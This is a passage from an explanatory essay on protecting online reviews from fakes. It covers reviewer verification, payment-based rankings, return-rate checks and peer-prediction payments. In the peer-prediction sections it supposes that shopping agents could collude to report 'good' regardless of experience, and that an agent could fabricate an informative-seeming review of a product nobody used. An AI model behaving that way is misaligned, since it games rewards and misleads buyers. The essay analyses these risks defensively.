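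Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to real transactions. Ordinary stores could similarly allow each verified person one review per product, and only after buying it. Fifty fake reviews of a kettle would then require 50 people and 50 orders, so one operator couldn't post them from invented accounts. But the rule wouldn't stop paid reviewers on Amazon, who are real people with real orders, or someone who rents out an account to a fraudster's agent.

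Several schemes could supply the verification:

- **Identifying the agent's operator.** Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets stores check a digital signature from an approved agent. A store that knew which company ran an agent could hold the company responsible for invented reviews.
- **Recording the user's permission.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" to document what a user authorized an agent to buy. A similar record for reviews could show whether the user had approved the stars and the text.
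- **Proving that the user is one person.** *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer give each person one credential. A website would see a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but can't be matched with the person's pseudonyms elsewhere.

Visa and Google designed their systems for purchases, so platforms would have to extend them to reviews. All three approaches would make reviewers easier to identify or count, but would not show whether they liked the product.

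### Checking opinions against records

Some evidence of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates online services by how other agents spend money. It uses 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system for very small automatic payments.

Suppose your agent has paid $4 to a weather-data service. Another agent has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a translation service. In the simplest version of the method, the translation service's score for your agent is $4, the smallest payment in the chain connecting them. A cheat could create 1,000 fake customers for a worthless translation service, but those customers would add nothing to its score unless they also paid the weather service. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake score can't exceed what the cheat spends at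 honest services your agent already uses.

A test of Anduin covered 813 buyers who later tried a new service. Anduin's best version put the service each buyer chose in first place in 22.8% of cases, while ranking services by their number of customers did so in only 3.7%. A standard method, which counts the customers a service shares with the services a buyer already uses, did so in 23.2%. But under that method a cheat could reach first place for all 813 buyers for $358, while under Anduin it would cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent.

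The protection is weaker against a cheat with a narrower target. Reaching first place for the biggest spender would cost only $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. The cheat might also get some value for its money by using the services it bought.

The test also measures what buyers chose, and buyers can choose badly. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction, and Ramji and colleagues found that counting the separate days on which a buyer paid a service gave the most accurate predictions. This measure works for weather data, but not for products that most households rarely buy, such as kettles.

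For kettles, returns and complaints are more useful, but a platform first has to know how many are normal. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this from the sellers with the lowest complaint rates. If good kettle sellers typically have a 4% return rate, a seller with a 15% rate and glowing reviews deserves a closer look. The estimate becomes unreliable if nearly honest sellers are no longer the largest group.

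Records can also mislead. A seller can lower its return rate by making returns difficult or by letting unhappy buyers keep the product. A rival's agents could raise it by ordering 100 kettles and sending them all back, which might cost the rival very little if returns were free. Records also can't show whether a shoe is comfortable if the owner never returns it. They therefore work best as a check on opinions and can't replace them.

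### Paying reviewers for honest opinions

Peer prediction pays people for opinions that nobody can verify, based on how well one person's report predicts another's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

In an example adapted here to kettles, half of all models are good and half are bad. A good model satisfies 85% of its buyers, and a bad one 45%. Someone who gets a disappointing kettle should lower their opinion of the model, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the platform paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, the disappointed buyer would expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

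Peer prediction removes that temptation. The platform uses each buyer's report to predict the next buyer's. After a report of "bad", it predicts a 54% chance that the next buyer will report "good", and after a report of "good", it predicts a 71% chance. It then pays the first buyer based on the probability it gave to the next buyer's actual report. In this example, the payment is $2 plus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is always less than $2.

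| First buyer reports | Payment if next report is "good" | Payment if next report is "bad" | Average for a disappointed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (the truth) | $1.38 | $1.22 | $1.31 |
| "Good" (a lie) | $1.66 | $0.76 | $1.25 |

Reviewing honestly pays about six cents more than lying, provided the next buyer is honest too. Reviewers can leave these calculations to the platform, but they have to trust it to get them right.

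A six-cent incentive is too small to offset a bribe. Miller and colleagues point out that the platform can multiply all the payments to outweigh a reviewer's other interests. To outweigh a $5 bribe for a positive report, it would have to multiply them by more than 70. The difference between the highest and lowest payments would then exceed $60, while the kettle being reviewed costs $15.

Collusion is an even bigger problem. If every buyer reports "good" regardless of experience, each earns $1.66, compared with an average of about $1.37 when everyone is honest. A disappointed buyer who reported "bad" while the others kept reporting "good" would get only $1.38. People might never notice this, but shopping agents trying to earn as much as possible could. Thousands of copies of the same model might all end up reporting "good" without communicating with each other.

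Miller and colleagues suggest funding each reviewer's payment from another reviewer's account, so that the group as a whole can't profit. The platform could also wait until the reports are in to choose at random which reviewers to compare, and pay an expert to check suspicious patterns. The researchers leave open whether a smaller group could still gain at the expense of honest reviewers. The method also suits products better than sellers, because a seller can vary the quality of its service, so one buyer's experience may not predict the next buyer's.

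Language models have made it possible to apply peer prediction to written reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model estimate how well one review predicts the content of another. On Yelp restaurant reviews and expert reviews of AI conference papers, average scores fell when they deleted every other sentence from a review or replaced it with a review of something else.

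Human reviews of the conference papers scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. The gap widened when the researchers gave credit only for information beyond the paper's abstract. A store could likewise give credit only for information beyond the product description, so that an agent earned nothing for paraphrasing it.

This is promising for rewards like Taobao's, which pay for detail. But Lu and colleagues didn't test AI-written restaurant reviews, and today's models are far better than GPT-4. An agent could also read 50 existing reviews and write a 51st that predicts the 52nd very well, even if nobody has used the product. To prevent this, the platform would also have to give no credit for information already in earlier reviews.

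Researchers have since applied similar methods to AI. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses peer prediction to identify paid online workers who submit a language model's answers as their own. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the same technique to evaluate and train language models without trusted answers. In the second paper, one model predicts another's answer with and without seeing a third's, and the improvement in its prediction measures how informative the third answer was. An important difference from shopping is that no seller is offering the participants money for a particular answer.

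### Privacy, exclusion and platform power

Most of these remedies require someone to collect more information about buyers. Reports on every purchase could reveal a buyer's illness, pregnancy or religion, even if the buyer used a pseudonym. Anduin works because x402 payments are on public ledgers, where anyone can see which accounts pay which services. Few shoppers would accept a public record of their household purchases. A store could do the calculations privately, but that would make them harder for outsiders to check.

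Strict identity rules would silence some honest customers, including people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to hide their names. Newcomers would suffer too. Anduin can't recommend anything to a buyer with no payment history, and it can't rate a new service until a connected buyer tries it. eBay's automatic feedback originally helped with this problem because, according to Value Added Resource, it was available only to sellers with ten or fewer ratings. Independent checks can also cost too much for small purchases. Ramji and colleagues note that some evaluators of agents' work charge a minimum of about $1, while the median x402 payment is one cent.

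The rules would also give platforms more power. A store that decides refunds, verifies reviewers and holds the return records can favor its own products or shopping agent. Amazon already blocks outside agents. If it also accepted automatic reports only from its own agent, it would control both the reviewer and the page where the review appears. Ramji and colleagues raise a similar concern about lists of approved services, which depend on one authority's judgment.

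Platforms could limit this power by publishing each seller's totals for orders, ratings, buyers who left no feedback, returns, and reviews changed or removed after a payment. These totals need not identify any buyer, as long as platforms withheld them for sellers with few orders. Outside agents could then calculate their own scores, and auditors could check a sample of the underlying records.
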